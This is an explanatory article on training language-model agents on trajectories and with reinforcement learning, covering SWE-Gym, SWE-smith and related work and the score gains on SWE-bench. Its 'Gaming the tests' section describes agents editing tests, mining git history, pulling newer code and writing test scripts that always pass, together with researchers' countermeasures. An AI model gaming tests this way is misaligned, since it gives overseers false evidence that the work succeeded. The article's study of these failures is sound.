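# Fine-tuning language models on agent trajectories to bring out autonomous task performance

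## What is agentic fine-tuning, and what would it mean for it to reveal an ability?

Agentic fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on tasks that it carries out step by step with tools, such as repairing software, browsing the web or operating a desktop. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Developers train models either to imitate records of earlier attempts or by rewarding them for success in an interactive environment (reinforcement learning). Scores on agent benchmarks often rise sharply afterwards, but it is hard to tell whether the training gave the model a new ability or brought out one it already had.

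### An agent at work

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the loop. A program around the model sends it a prompt with the goal and the available actions. The model writes an action, sometimes after writing some reasoning. The program parses the text, executes the action on a virtual machine, and appends the action and its outcome to the prompt, so the next step starts from the whole history.

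Suppose a small Python project has a function, `parse_duration`, that should turn "1h30m" into 5,400 seconds, and a user reports that it returns 3,600. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a small program for software tasks that requires each reply to contain reasoning and exactly one block with a shell command. Our agent works under similar rules. In its first reply, the model writes that it should find the function and makes a tool call by putting `grep -rn "def parse_duration" .` in the block. The program extracts the command, runs it and appends the observation, which is the command's output, here a file name and a line number. The model then prints the file and finds that the code stops reading after the first unit of time.

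The model then mistakenly writes two blocks in one reply, an edit and a test. The edit is correct, but nothing runs because the parser accepts only one block per reply. The program appends a format error and the loop continues. The model sends the edit alone, then the test, which prints 5400, and finally a command that prints a fixed completion phrase. The program stops when it detects that phrase.

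The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools, the action format and the stopping rule. The interface is a narrower term for the names and formats the model must use for the environment to accept its actions. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, offers one loop modelled on mini-swe-agent with a choice of two interfaces: a structured function call to a single shell tool or a labelled block of plain text. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with instructions, actions and observations in order. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the trajectories collected for training averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (word fragments).

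Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. Pan and colleagues used OpenHands, which provides a terminal and a file editor and leaves all planning to the model, and Moatless Tools, which leads the model through a predefined workflow. Stronger models seem to need less help from the scaffold. The developers of mini-swe-agent write on its page in the Python Package Index (PyPI) that they emphasized special tools in 2024, but that a year later a plain shell was enough to build a useful agent.

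### Elicited or taught

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. An ability is latent if the model has it but does not show it under ordinary prompting, and headroom is how much further elicitation could still raise measured performance. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn unsuspected capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Researchers have also built models with latent abilities on purpose. The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. In the controlled settings of *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), where researchers could inspect a model's internal workings, fine-tuning changed existing capabilities very little,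 and further fine-tuning could revive a capability that seemed lost.

But what does it mean for a model to "have" an ability? A language model gives some probability to almost any string, a perfect patch included, so in the strict sense it could already produce everything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore propose "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training that makes behaviours inside this set more frequent elicits; training that enlarges the set creates. Much reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point by design, and its ideal result is then a reweighting of what was there before:

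q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here p₀ is the probability of response y to prompt x before training, q is the probability after it, R is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. After training, a rare response a becomes more likely than a common response b if (R(a) − R(b))/β exceeds ln(p₀(b)/p₀(a)). If a correct patch is a thousand times less likely than a wrong one before training and earns one more unit of reward, it becomes more likely than the wrong one when β is below roughly 0.145, since ln 1000 is about 6.9. The model's score may then rise sharply even though it could already write the correct patch before training.

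Long tasks make the boundary hard to find. If a strict scaffold ended the run at the first malformed call, a model that got the format right half the time would get through twenty steps about once in a million attempts. Even pass@100, the share of tasks solved at least once in a hundred attempts, would be near zero, and the model would seem to lack the ability even if formatting were its only problem. Li and Liu place behaviours that need a series of improbable steps behind "barriers" at the edge of the accessible set. They offer the concept as a diagnostic aid, without a single agreed way to estimate it.

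Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, come at the problem from the training data: how much did the examples have to tell the model? A latent ability and an absent one can give the same score before training, so they look at the course of learning instead. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term is the sum of the model's losses on n training examples, each measured just before the model learns from that example. The second term is n times the average loss of the finished model, θ*, on unseen examples. The difference is the information that the model has absorbed and can use on new cases. With random labels, the expected difference is zero, because nothing the model learns from them carries over. If the ability is latent, a few examples may be enough, since they only have to indicate which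 of its existing abilities the model should use. An ability with many separate parts needs examples of most of them first, and the information gained per example rises before it falls.

In this scheme, format is simple enough that the model learns it early, so the loss drops quickly before any real gain in ability begins. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the tokens of the answer. They illustrate these patterns with toy models, which they do not present as accurate descriptions of a neural network. The experiments in *Bits That Count* support the main contrast between elicitation and teaching. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered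 up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. However, the tasks in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, which are very different from a twenty-turn repair, so it would be rash to assume that the exact ratios apply to agents.

### Four sources of a gain

When an agent's score rises after training, the simplest explanation is that the model now writes valid tool calls. In the repair above, it would send one block instead of two. This saves a turn if the scaffold lets the model retry after an invalid call, and can determine whether the run succeeds if the scaffold is strict.

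The model may also have picked up working habits that suit the scaffold, such as looking at a file before editing it, running the tests, and carrying on without waiting for approval. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous autonomous abilities, lists many failures of habit in its elicitation guidelines, such as doing part of a task and suggesting that somebody else finish it, trying to consult a human who is not there, and submitting unchecked work with plenty of budget left. METR calls these failures "spurious", along with formatting errors, because a small amount of training data or a better scaffold removes them on nearly all tasks at once.

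Planning and recovering from errors are deeper abilities. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested often proposed plausible plans and executed many of the steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties along the way. Pan and colleagues measured one symptom of this by counting runs in which the agent repeats the same action three times in a row. Before fine-tuning, their largest model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, did this on 29.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Fine-tuning lowered the figure, but this could be either because the model now works out what went wrong or merely because its training examples contain few repetitions. METR's categories don't settle the question either. METR treats losing track of the goal as a "real" failure with no obvious fix, but persisting too long with a bad approach as a "tradeoff", where the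 fix for one task may do harm on another. It described these categories as informed guesses and had not tested their validity.

Fine-tuning may also pass on knowledge from a stronger model. Pan and colleagues trained on 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that copies these may learn facts about software libraries and ways of tracking down bugs, as well as the format of the commands. Li and Liu make the general point that a model imitating good enough demonstrations can learn behaviour it would not have produced itself. Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model went from resolving 7.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified to 20.6%, but those two numbers don't separate the effects of the possible causes.

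Two invented models make the difficulty concrete. Each solves 10 tasks out of 100 before training and 30 after it.

| What changed | Extra tasks solved by model A | Extra tasks solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tool calls | 13 | 1 |
| Working habits | 5 | 2 |
| Planning and recovery | 2 | 7 |
| Knowledge from a stronger model | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Both models get the same benchmark score after fine-tuning. But if an evaluator gives the untrained models a parser that accepts any recognisable command, A's score rises to 23 and B's only to 11. Real gains don't simply add together, because one task may need both a valid call and a missing fact, and it stays unsolved until training supplies both.

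### Why an evaluator should care

Anyone who can rewrite a parser or assemble a few examples could get most of what training added to model A. Donoway and colleagues argue that this matters for safety, because actors with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, while teaching a model a new one takes more resources, in more predictable amounts. METR gives a related reason for measuring what a model could do after some improvement. A thief or an employee might fine-tune it, anyone can do so once the developer publishes the weights, and the many users of a widely deployed model will collectively try a great many prompts and tools. An evaluator who relied on model A's low score before training would badly underestimate what others could get it to do.

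Model B needs data and a teacher. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time building 2,438 tasks with working test environments, before paying to run stronger models on any of them. That is a modest effort for a company but a considerable one for one person. They also released the tasks and the trajectories, so the next group doesn't have to repeat that work. An evaluator who judges an ability too difficult to teach may therefore be right for only a short time.

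METR points out that evaluators will underestimate a model if they miss an easy fix and overestimate it if they wrongly treat a failure as spurious.

### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on agentic fine-tuning comes from SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took resolved issues from 12 open-source Python repositories and paired each with the code change that had fixed it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to produce a patch. Hidden tests then check the patch. Some of them fail on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the patch passes all the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues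 (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, point out that 46% of these 500 come from a single project, the web framework Django.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests require details that a correct solution need not have; one set imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests check for more than the issue describes, as when the issue describes one bug and the tests cover three. OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble solving, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply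 to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of all 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated.

The audit also found that models had already been exposed to some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, and each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. On one Django problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the issue did not specify. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of exposure.

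Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the rating "Flawed". According to the page, scores improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and reran key models. Part of any difference between two published scores may therefore come from the test setup rather than the model.

Comparing one model before and after training, on the same scaffold, avoids some of these problems because the same faulty tests affect both scores. The faults also matter less for a rise from 7% to 20% than for a comparison between two models that both score near 80%. Prior exposure to the answers is a harder problem. A model that has memorised a fix but cannot use the tools fails the task, then passes once it has learned to use them. This gain is elicitation in the full sense, but it reveals a memory of the answer rather than skill at repairing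 software. Pan and colleagues took their training tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench, which keeps the answers out of the trajectories but cannot remove what the base model had already read.

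## How is a model trained on agent trajectories?

Most published work on software agents follows the same pipeline. Researchers build tasks that come with a working environment and an automatic check, let a model attempt them, and keep the attempts that pass. They turn these attempts into sequences of tokens, train a model on them, and test it in a scaffold on a benchmark. Reinforcement learning merges the middle steps, because the model being trained makes the attempts itself and learns from the failures too.

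### Building the tasks

A training task needs the same parts as a problem in SWE-bench, plus an environment where the code runs. GitHub has plenty of code and problem descriptions. The environment is harder to set up, because old versions of a project need old versions of many libraries, and Python has no universal way to install them.

Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from real GitHub issues in 358 suitable repositories. None of the tasks came with a runnable environment, so the researchers configured the dependencies themselves for 11 of the repositories. They kept a task only if the developers' fix passed more tests than the old code. Nearly a third of the 2,438 remaining tasks come from the data library pandas.

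Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order by setting up one environment per repository and then breaking the code inside it. An agent gets up to 100 steps to install the project and run its tests, and a person spends about seven minutes checking the result. To create bugs, a language model inserts a mistake into a function or rewrites the function from its header and documentation alone, while a script deletes conditions or swaps operators. A model also undoes old pull requests (changes that developers submitted for review), and another script combines bugs into larger ones. A bug counts only if it breaks a test that used to pass. Finally, a model writes an issue report from the bug, a failing test and the test output.

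This method is very cheap, although the total of $1,360 includes issue reports for only about 10,000 of the 50,137 bugs. Reports for the rest would add $800 to $1,000 at the stated prices. The kind of bug also affects how well the trained model performs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained small models on equal numbers of successful attempts at each kind. Training on mistakes that a model had inserted on request, the most common kind in the dataset, gave a resolve rate of 5.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.6–9.2% for rewrites, scripted changes and undone pull requests.

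*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) builds tasks from commits, the changes saved in a repository's history. Most commits have no issue report and some have no tests, so a model writes whatever is missing. The model tends to write vague reports if it sees only the code change, so it is also given the failing tests and their output. Training on 400 trajectories from tasks with synthetic reports gave a resolve rate of 27.8%, compared with 28.0% for 400 trajectories from tasks with real reports.

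Few merged pull requests make usable tasks. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, ran the tests before and after 102,582 of them and kept 2,308, about 2%. They saved storage by building one environment per repository per quarter, since a project's dependencies change much more slowly than its code.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process on a much larger scale. The project started with about 572,000 pull requests and used agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2 to do the work. One agent reads the installation notes, another writes the recipe for the environment, a third writes the test script and a fourth diagnoses failures. The system then runs each test script twice. The script must fail with only the new tests added and pass once the fix is added as well. The whole run took about two weeks on 64 machines and produced 45,320 environments at roughly $20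 each.

| Dataset | Starting material | Tasks | Repositories | Reported cost of building | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, by Pan and colleagues | Real issues | 2,438 | 11 | 200 hours of labour, 10,000 processor-core hours | 6 TB |
| SWE-smith, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Inserted bugs | 50,137 | 128 | 20 hours of labour, $1,360 | 295 GB |
| R2E-Gym training subset, by Jain and colleagues | Commits | 4,578 | 10 | – | 4 TB |
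| SWE-Next, by Liang and colleagues | Merged pull requests | 2,308 | 3,971 searched | 30 hours of running time | 639 GB |
| OpenSWE, by Fu and colleagues | Pull requests with issues | 45,320 | 12,800 | $891,000 | – |

The costs cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Task counts are also an imperfect guide, because SWE-smith has more tasks than OpenSWE but draws them from a hundredth as many repositories.

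### Collecting and filtering attempts

The simplest way to get trajectories is to have a stronger model, the teacher, attempt the tasks. The success rate depends heavily on the teacher. On the 230 easier tasks in SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues got 67 successes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from GPT-4o under the same settings. They kept 491 of about 6,000 attempts for training. Yang, Lieret and colleagues used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and limited each attempt to 75 steps and $2. Of their 17,906 attempts, 36% succeeded.

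Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on attempts that passed the tests. The tests check only the final patch, so lucky or wasteful attempts can pass as easily as careful ones. Liang and colleagues therefore added requirements for the steps the agent takes. Their scaffold rejects a submission until the agent has changed some code and run at least one test, and it doesn't reveal which tests will decide the outcome. They also kept attempts in which a test failed before the final repair, so that the training data would include examples of recovery.

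Keeping only successful attempts biases the training data toward easy tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 25 of 30 attempts at one task and in 1 of 30 at another. Without a limit, the easy task supplies 25 of the 26 training examples, but a cap of two successes per task reduces its share to two of three. Pan and colleagues used this cap and chose the successful attempts with the fewest turns. Yang, Lieret and colleagues used a cap of three, after finding that repeated successes on the same tasks made the trained model worse.

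The evidence for any particular cap is weak. Pan and colleagues tested several on a model with 7 billion parameters, using SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks:

| Cap per task | Trajectories | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| None | 172 | 9.3% |

The results with a cap of two and with no cap differ by one task out of 300. The clearer benefit of the cap is that it uses roughly a third of the data.

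Fu and colleagues filtered by difficulty instead. They had the model GLM-4.7 attempt each task four times and kept only the tasks it solved once or twice. This removed trivial tasks, such as one whose issue report names the file and the exact text to change, and tasks that nobody could solve from the description. The sampling and selection cost another $576,000 and left about 13,000 trajectories. With the cost of the environments included, each trajectory cost about $113.

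The model being trained can also generate the attempts. In each round it tries the tasks, and the researchers add its successes to the training set and fine-tune it again. With the fixed workflow of Moatless Tools, Pan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 9.0% and then 10.0% on SWE-bench Lite over two rounds, while their 32-billion-parameter model rose from 19.0% to 19.7% and improved no further. In the less constrained OpenHands scaffold, adding 868 of the larger model's own successes to 491 from the teacher models lowered the score from 15.3% to 8.7%. Tasks that the model never solves add nothing to the training set, so each round mostly trains it on what it can already do.

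### The imitation loss

For training, a trajectory becomes one long sequence of tokens, x₁ to x_T, in which the task description and the observations alternate with the model's thoughts and actions. In trajectory SFT the model learns to predict only the parts that an agent has to write. A mask m marks them:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

Here p_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the next token. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in thoughts and actions and 0 for instructions and observations. Tokens with a mask of 0 remain in the context, so the model learns to choose an action based on what a command returned, but it isn't trained to predict that output. If the model gives the three tokens of an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.25)/3, or about 0.77. The length of the file it has just read doesn't enter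 into this calculation.

Researchers can also mask some of the agent's own steps, as Fu and colleagues do for any step that led to an error message. In the `parse_duration` repair, the reply with two blocks would have a mask of 0 and the corrected reply after it a mask of 1. The model would then learn how to continue after a format error without learning to make one. Training on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions seems to help. Jain and colleagues report a resolve rate of 34.4% with the thoughts and 30.4% without them.

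Training takes much less work than making the data. Pan and colleagues trained on their trajectories for at most five passes, using two to eight Nvidia H100 processors. More passes don't fix one weakness of imitation, however. During training the model always continues from the teacher's history, but at test time it continues from its own, which soon includes mistakes the teacher never made.

### Learning from rewards

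Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own attempts. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected. This quantity is the action's advantage. As *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of G attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

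Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The reward rᵢ is typically 1 if attempt i passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, use a simple version in which every group comes from the current model and serves for one update. The update then follows the gradient of

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ Âᵢ · log π_θ(oᵢ,ₜ | q, oᵢ,₁, …, oᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ]

with the advantages held fixed. Here q is the task, oᵢ,ₜ is token t of attempt i, π_θ is the model's probability for that token, and N is the number of tokens in the whole group. For an agent, the sums cover only the tokens that the model wrote, as in imitation. Apart from the sign and the averaging, the formula differs from the imitation loss only in the weights. Rejection sampling gives a successful attempt a weight of 1 and a failed one a weight of 0, while GRPO gives failures a negative weight, so the model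 becomes less likely to repeat them.

Suppose the model attempts the `parse_duration` repair four times and passes once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Other outcomes give different weights:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
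|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, while a task the model always or never solves has none. DAPO, an extension of GRPO, drops the groups of attempts at such tasks so that they don't take up computation. Yang, Liu and colleagues tried to filter out these tasks before training. They had an earlier version of their model attempt each task 16 times, then removed all the tasks it always solved and 90% of those it never solved. During training, each update used 16 tasks with 64 attempts per task, and an attempt could last 200 turns. If only one of the 64 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9.

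Tasks can also change as the model improves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model in two roles: it inserts bugs into a repository and then repairs them. The repairer receives no issue report, only tests that define the correct behaviour. It earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for inserting a bug depends on the share s of repair attempts that succeed:

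- −1 if the bug fails the automatic validity checks;
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8s if s lies between 0 and 1.

A bug that one attempt in eight repairs earns a reward of 0.775, while a bug that half of them repair earns only 0.1. A plain reward for valid bugs worked almost as well, and Wei and colleagues suspect this is because a single noisy number gives the model too little information about what makes a bug hard. Two other choices mattered more. Self-play did better than training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs. Simple instructions to insert a bug produced mostly trivial one-line changes, so Wei and colleagues told the model to remove substantial pieces of code or revert past changes.

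### One reward for a long attempt

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, which makes it hard to credit the right steps. If all four attempts at `parse_duration` open with the same search command, the one positive and three negative contributions for that command cancel exactly, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. This is reasonable because the command did not distinguish the successful attempt from the failed ones.

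After that the attempts diverge, and the signal becomes less reliable. If the successful attempt made a pointless edit and then reversed it, that edit gets +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. If a failed attempt found the faulty line but botched the repair, its good search gets −0.58. Useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so these errors tend to average out over many attempts. But a 200-turn attempt has many irrelevant steps that share in the reward, so training needs more attempts to separate them from the useful ones.

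Longer attempts also count more when the loss is averaged over all tokens in a batch, so a failure of 40,000 tokens has four times the weight of one of 10,000. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* uses this averaging and adds a penalty for excessive length to the test-based reward.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the attempt and a teacher model scores each token. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is ln 3, about 1.1. Yang, Liu and colleagues took their teachers from earlier stages of the same model's training, so they didn't need a stronger outside model. In a test on competition mathematics, distillation raised the score from 89.9 to 92.0 within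 30 updates, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. The comparison is weak evidence about agents, because mathematics problems don't involve long exchanges with an environment. The team still relied on rewards from tests for the software stage of training.

### Gaming the tests

Any patch that passes the tests counts as a success, however the agent produced it. An agent with a shell may be able to edit the tests, find the fix in the repository's history, or download a newer version of the project. Wei and colleagues prevent the first two by restoring the original test files before scoring and replacing the repository's history with a single commit. Fu and colleagues remove every trajectory that contains the command `git pull`, which downloads newer code.

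Both kinds of training can reinforce such tricks. Rejection sampling records the trick as a success, and the model learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, a trick that works in one attempt out of 64 gets the same large advantage as a rare legitimate solution and soon becomes more common.

The agents that build environments can also take shortcuts, such as writing a test script that always reports success. The fourth agent in Fu and colleagues' system therefore also inspects scripts that pass, looking for fixed results and other ways around real testing. Weak tests are harder to catch. In one task that Fu and colleagues describe, the issue calls for checking a commit's full identifier, but a patch that compares only the first seven characters passes. This test rewards a wrong solution even when no agent cheats, so restoring the test files would not help.

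### Running the trained model

Researchers test the trained model in a scaffold, usually the one that produced its trajectories. Liang and colleagues also use the same 40-step limit for collecting trajectories and for testing. Pan and colleagues end a test run after 100 turns or when it fills the model's context of about 32,000 tokens, while Fu and colleagues allow 300 steps and 128,000 tokens. Differences in scores between groups therefore reflect these limits as well as training.

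Like Pan and colleagues, other groups keep the benchmark's projects out of their training data. Jain and colleagues dropped almost half of their 8,135 tasks for this reason, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues excluded all 12 SWE-bench repositories from the start. Fu and colleagues describe removing only the individual tasks that appear in SWE-bench Verified, which could leave other tasks from the same projects in the training set.

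Some published scores also depend on a second trained model, a verifier, which picks the most promising of several attempts. Pan and colleagues trained theirs on 1,318 successful trajectories and 1,318 failed ones, which rejection sampling would have discarded. Their fine-tuned model resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts.

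## How much does training raise software-engineering scores?

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that many groups use for these experiments, resolves about 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before agentic training. Pan and colleagues raised this to 20.6% with 491 trajectories, and the two-stage recipe in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) raised it to 62.2% with about 313,000. Pan and colleagues' experiment is small by current standards but still one of the most informative, because they recorded how the agents behaved as well as how often they succeeded.

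### SWE-Gym before and after training

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on the same trajectories, 424 from GPT-4o and 67 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran each model in OpenHands before and after fine-tuning. In the table, an empty patch means the agent finished without changing any code, and a loop again means three identical actions in a row.

| SWE-bench Verified, before → after | 7B | 14B | 32B |
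|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 1.8% → 10.6% | 4.0% → 16.4% | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| Empty patches | 45.8% → 33.8% | 44.9% → 14.5% | 9.5% → 13.8% |
| Runs with a loop | 39.6% → 21.0% | 32.1% → 21.3% | 29.4% → 23.8% |
| Average turns | 21.9 → 35.3 | 25.5 → 30.1 | 24.6 → 31.6 |

Training mattered more than size here, since the trained 7B model resolves more issues than the untrained 32B model.

The fall in empty patches, where the agent changes no code, explains very little of the gain. Before training, the 7B model changed some code in 54.2% of its runs and resolved 1.8% of the issues, so about 3.3% of its patches were correct. If training had only made it submit patches more often, at the same quality, its resolve rate would have risen to about 2.2%. It rose to 10.6% because about 16% of the patches were now correct. For the 14B model, the same calculation gives a resolve rate of 6.2%, but the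 actual rate was 16.4%.

The improvement in patch quality is clearest in the 32B model. Its resolve rate nearly tripled even though its share of empty patches rose from 9.5% to 13.8%, so the share of its non-empty patches that were correct rose from about 8% to 24%. The extra empty patches may come from longer runs, since an agent that fills its context while still reading files ends without changing anything. It isn't clear from these counts why the patches improved. The model may have found the right file more often, understood the bug better or tested its work.

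Loops became rarer in all three models on this benchmark. For the 32B model, they fell by 5.6 percentage points while the resolve rate rose by 13.6, so fewer loops would explain less than half of the gain even if every run that no longer looped ended in a correct fix. On SWE-bench Lite, the same model looped slightly more often after training (18.1% of runs, up from 16.7%), yet its score rose from 3.0% to 15.3%. For the 7B model, loops fell by more than the score rose, so fewer loops could explain all of the gain.

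Yang, Lieret and colleagues studied repetition more directly in the 32B model they trained on SWE-smith, using a looser measure that counts repeated uses of the same command even on different parts of a file. More than a quarter of the trained model's runs contained at least ten repetitions in a row, compared with under 4% for its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs with that much repetition failed 89% of the time. But having the scaffold interrupt the repetition did not seem to improve the resolve rate, so repetition looks more like a sign that an agent is already stuck than the reason it fails.

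In 53% of its failed runs, the trained model hit a limit on steps or cost, often before it had changed any source code. When it ended a run itself, its patch was correct 60% of the time, close to the teacher's 63%, although its overall score was 40.2% and the teacher's was 58.2%. These two rates may be close partly because the trained model finishes mainly on easier tasks.

### Several attempts at each issue

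Pan and colleagues' trained 32B model solved 37.8% of the issues at least once in eight attempts and 42.8% at least once in sixteen, so it could produce a correct patch for about twice as many issues as it resolved on the first attempt. When the learned verifier chose among the attempts without seeing the hidden tests, the model's score was 29.8% with eight attempts and 32.0% with sixteen. That is about half of the improvement possible from always choosing a correct patch when there was one.

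These results show that the trained model had unused ability, but not whether training created it. Answering that would require the same curve for the untrained model, and Pan and colleagues plot it only for the trained one. If the untrained model also solved about 40% of the issues within sixteen attempts, training would mostly have made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve occasionally.

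Jain and colleagues combined two verifiers to choose among repeated attempts at each issue. One reads the trajectory and estimates the chance of success, and the other runs tests written for the issue by a separately trained agent. Each verifier levelled off at 42–43% when used alone, while the combination reached 51.0% with 26 attempts. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of the issues. The model scored 34.4% with a single attempt, which is the figure to compare with other models' single-attempt scores.

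### Learning from its own successes

Training achieved much less without a teacher. Adding the 32B model's own successful trajectories to its training data lowered its score in OpenHands, and two rounds of self-training in the more constrained Moatless Tools barely changed its score.

Over those two rounds of self-training, the 32B model's empty patches fell from 24.3% to 9.7%. It submitted many more patches but resolved almost no more issues, so the share of its submitted patches that were correct fell from about 25% to 22%. The 7B model shows the same pattern, with its share falling from about 16% to 13%. Imitating a teacher had improved the patches, whereas self-training seems mainly to have taught the models to submit a patch more often. However, the additional patches may have been for harder issues that the models had previously given up on.

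Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this again in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, using the SWE-Gym tasks and stronger models. They first trained two base models on successful attempts by a larger model, Kimi K2. After this training, Qwen2.5-72B scored 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified and GLM-4.5-Air scored 35.2%. Up to three rounds of training on the models' own successful attempts then added little, raising the scores to 44.0% and 38.0%.

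Hints worked better, raising the two models' scores to 51.2% and 42.0%. After a failed attempt, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compares a shortened record of the attempt with the reference fix and writes a hint, usually one sentence long. The agent tries again with the hint at the start of its instructions, and the researchers add the new attempt to the training data if it succeeds. The agent gets no hints at test time. DeepSeek-V3 does worse on the benchmark than the Qwen model it was helping, so the Qwen model was probably not just copying a stronger one. But the hints carried some information from the reference fix into the training data.

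Compared with plain self-training, the hints raised the Qwen model's single-attempt score by 7.2 points but its pass@5 by only 3.0. The hints therefore mostly made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve occasionally.

SWE-Master, another system built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 57.8% after fine-tuning on trajectories and 61.4% after subsequent reinforcement learning, according to a comparison compiled by Fu and colleagues.

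Some of the patches counted as successes in these experiments are wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited the SWE-Gym tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models counted a test as too strict only if they could write a reasonable alternative fix that failed it when run, and 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had such a test. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if they had a script showing that it broke something that had worked before. At least 26% of the passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model were wrong by this standard. Pan and colleagues filtered their 491 trajectories with the same kind of tests, so their training set probably contains wrong patches too, though the share could be quite different for patches from GPT-4o and Claude.

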